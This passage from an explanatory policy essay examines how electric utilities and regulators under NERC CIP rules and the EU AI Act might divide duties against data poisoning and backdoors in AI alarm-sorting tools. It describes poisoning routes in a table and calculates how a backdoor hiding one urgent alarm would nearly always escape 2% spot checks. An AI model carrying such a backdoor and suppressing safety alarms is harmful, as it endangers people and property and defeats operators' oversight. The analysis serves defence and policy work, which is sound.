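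The electricity industry does have binding rules, set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its standard CIP-010 requires companies on the high-voltage grid to keep a baseline record of the software on important systems and authorise changes to it. CIP-013 requires them to plan for supply-chain risks, which includes checking that a vendor's software is authentic and unaltered. But when auditors check whether a company has carried out its plan, they don't examine the terms of its contracts or whether the vendor complies with them.

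These rules predate language models. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can update a model and change how a tool behaves without altering the CIP-010 baseline, so the update may never go through the utility's change process. This could easily happen if the model runs on the vendor's computers. The standards also centre on systems whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, and a utility could argue that a tool that only ranks alarms is not such a system. Many local distribution companies fall largely outside the standards.

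Health care has a stricter rule on one point, requiring manufacturers that seek US approval for an internet-capable medical device to supply a software bill of materials.

### Who has to check the alarm sorter?

In the EU, the utility's duties depend first on whether its alarm sorter is a safety component. The utility could argue that the sorter only puts alarms in order. A regulator could answer that a missed alarm about an overheating transformer endangers people and property. If the regulator is right, the utility is the provider, because it adapted the model for this purpose and put it into service under its own name. The utility would then have to deal with poisoned components, even though it can't read the pretraining data.

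The AI Act requires a provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a utility could get such an agreement if it downloaded its base model from a website and has never spoken to the developer.

The table assumes that the sorter is high-risk and that the EU duties have begun.

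| Possible problem | Who can check for it | Specific duty in the EU | Specific duty in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages in the pretraining data | The developer, imperfectly | Utility, "where appropriate"; the developer publishes a summary | None |
| A model file altered after release | The utility, if the developer signed it | Utility | Utility, if the grid standards cover the sorter |
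| A backdoor in the downloaded weights | The developer or the utility, imperfectly | Utility, "where appropriate" | None |
| False records in the alarm archive | The utility | Utility | None specific to training data |

If the utility had bought the sorter as a finished product, the vendor would normally be the provider. The utility would still have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

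In both cases, poison that the developer doesn't know about can pass every check on paper. The utility's best remaining protection is then to check the sorter's work. It could have engineers inspect a random 2% of the alarms marked "not urgent". If a backdoor hid $k$ urgent alarms among them, the chance of finding at least one would be

$$1 - 0.98^{k}$$

or 87% for 100 hidden alarms, 18% for ten and 2% for one. Such spot checks would probably expose a fault that recurs, but an attacker who needs to hide only one alarm would nearly always succeed. Against that attacker, the utility needs something that doesn't depend on the model, such as a fixed temperature limit that always calls an engineer.

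### Should the duty fall on developers or operators?

The main argument for putting duties on base model developers is that only they can examine the pretraining data, record where it came from and retrain the model. One thorough check by the developer also protects every downstream system, while a hundred utilities would each have to do a worse check of their own. Utilities have little bargaining power with large AI companies. And when a failure hits all utilities together, each bears only part of the losses, so each is likely to spend too little on prevention.

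However, developers don't know what customers will do with a general-purpose model. The same model might sort alarms at one company and draft newsletters at another, and vetting it for the most dangerous possible use would make little sense. Developers also can't guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. Rules for developers would be hard to enforce too, because the open models with the most adapted versions on Hugging Face come from a Chinese company, and a volunteer who publishes a free model has no income from it to pay a fine.

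The argument for putting duties on operators is that they control how much harm a bad answer can do. They decide whether the model can open a breaker, who reviews its output and what happens when it fails. These controls protect against accidents, prompt injection and adversarial examples as well as data poisoning. Operators also already answer to regulators who can inspect them. But requiring them to vouch for a base model would mostly produce unverified certificates, because operators have no way to check the claims they sign.

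Duties are best divided according to what each party controls. Developers should keep and protect records of their data, sign their models, publish the results of security tests and tell customers promptly about any flaw. Vendors should name the base model and announce changes to it. Operators should limit the model's permissions, keep an inventory and maintain a fallback they have practised. Nearly all of this is already in the voluntary guidance, so legislators could start by making the least disputed parts compulsory for systems that can affect a physical process.

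That would still leave the shared risk, which nobody can measure until a public body collects the operators' inventories. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a related proposal from the advocacy group ARI, which wants the US government to treat the AI industry as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Designation would make federal resources available but wouldn't by itself oblige developers to check their data. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, puts more emphasis on operators' ability to keep services running and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

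There is also disagreement about when to introduce rules. Early rules could lock in methods that researchers soon show to be useless, as may already have happened with the advice to add clean data. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* for acting before AI is so deeply embedded in infrastructure that changes become too expensive. They compare today to the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. The comparison supports early rules on inventories, fallbacks and the right to switch AI features off, which are cheap to design in and expensive to add later. It gives less support to early rules on detecting poison, because detection methods are still changing.
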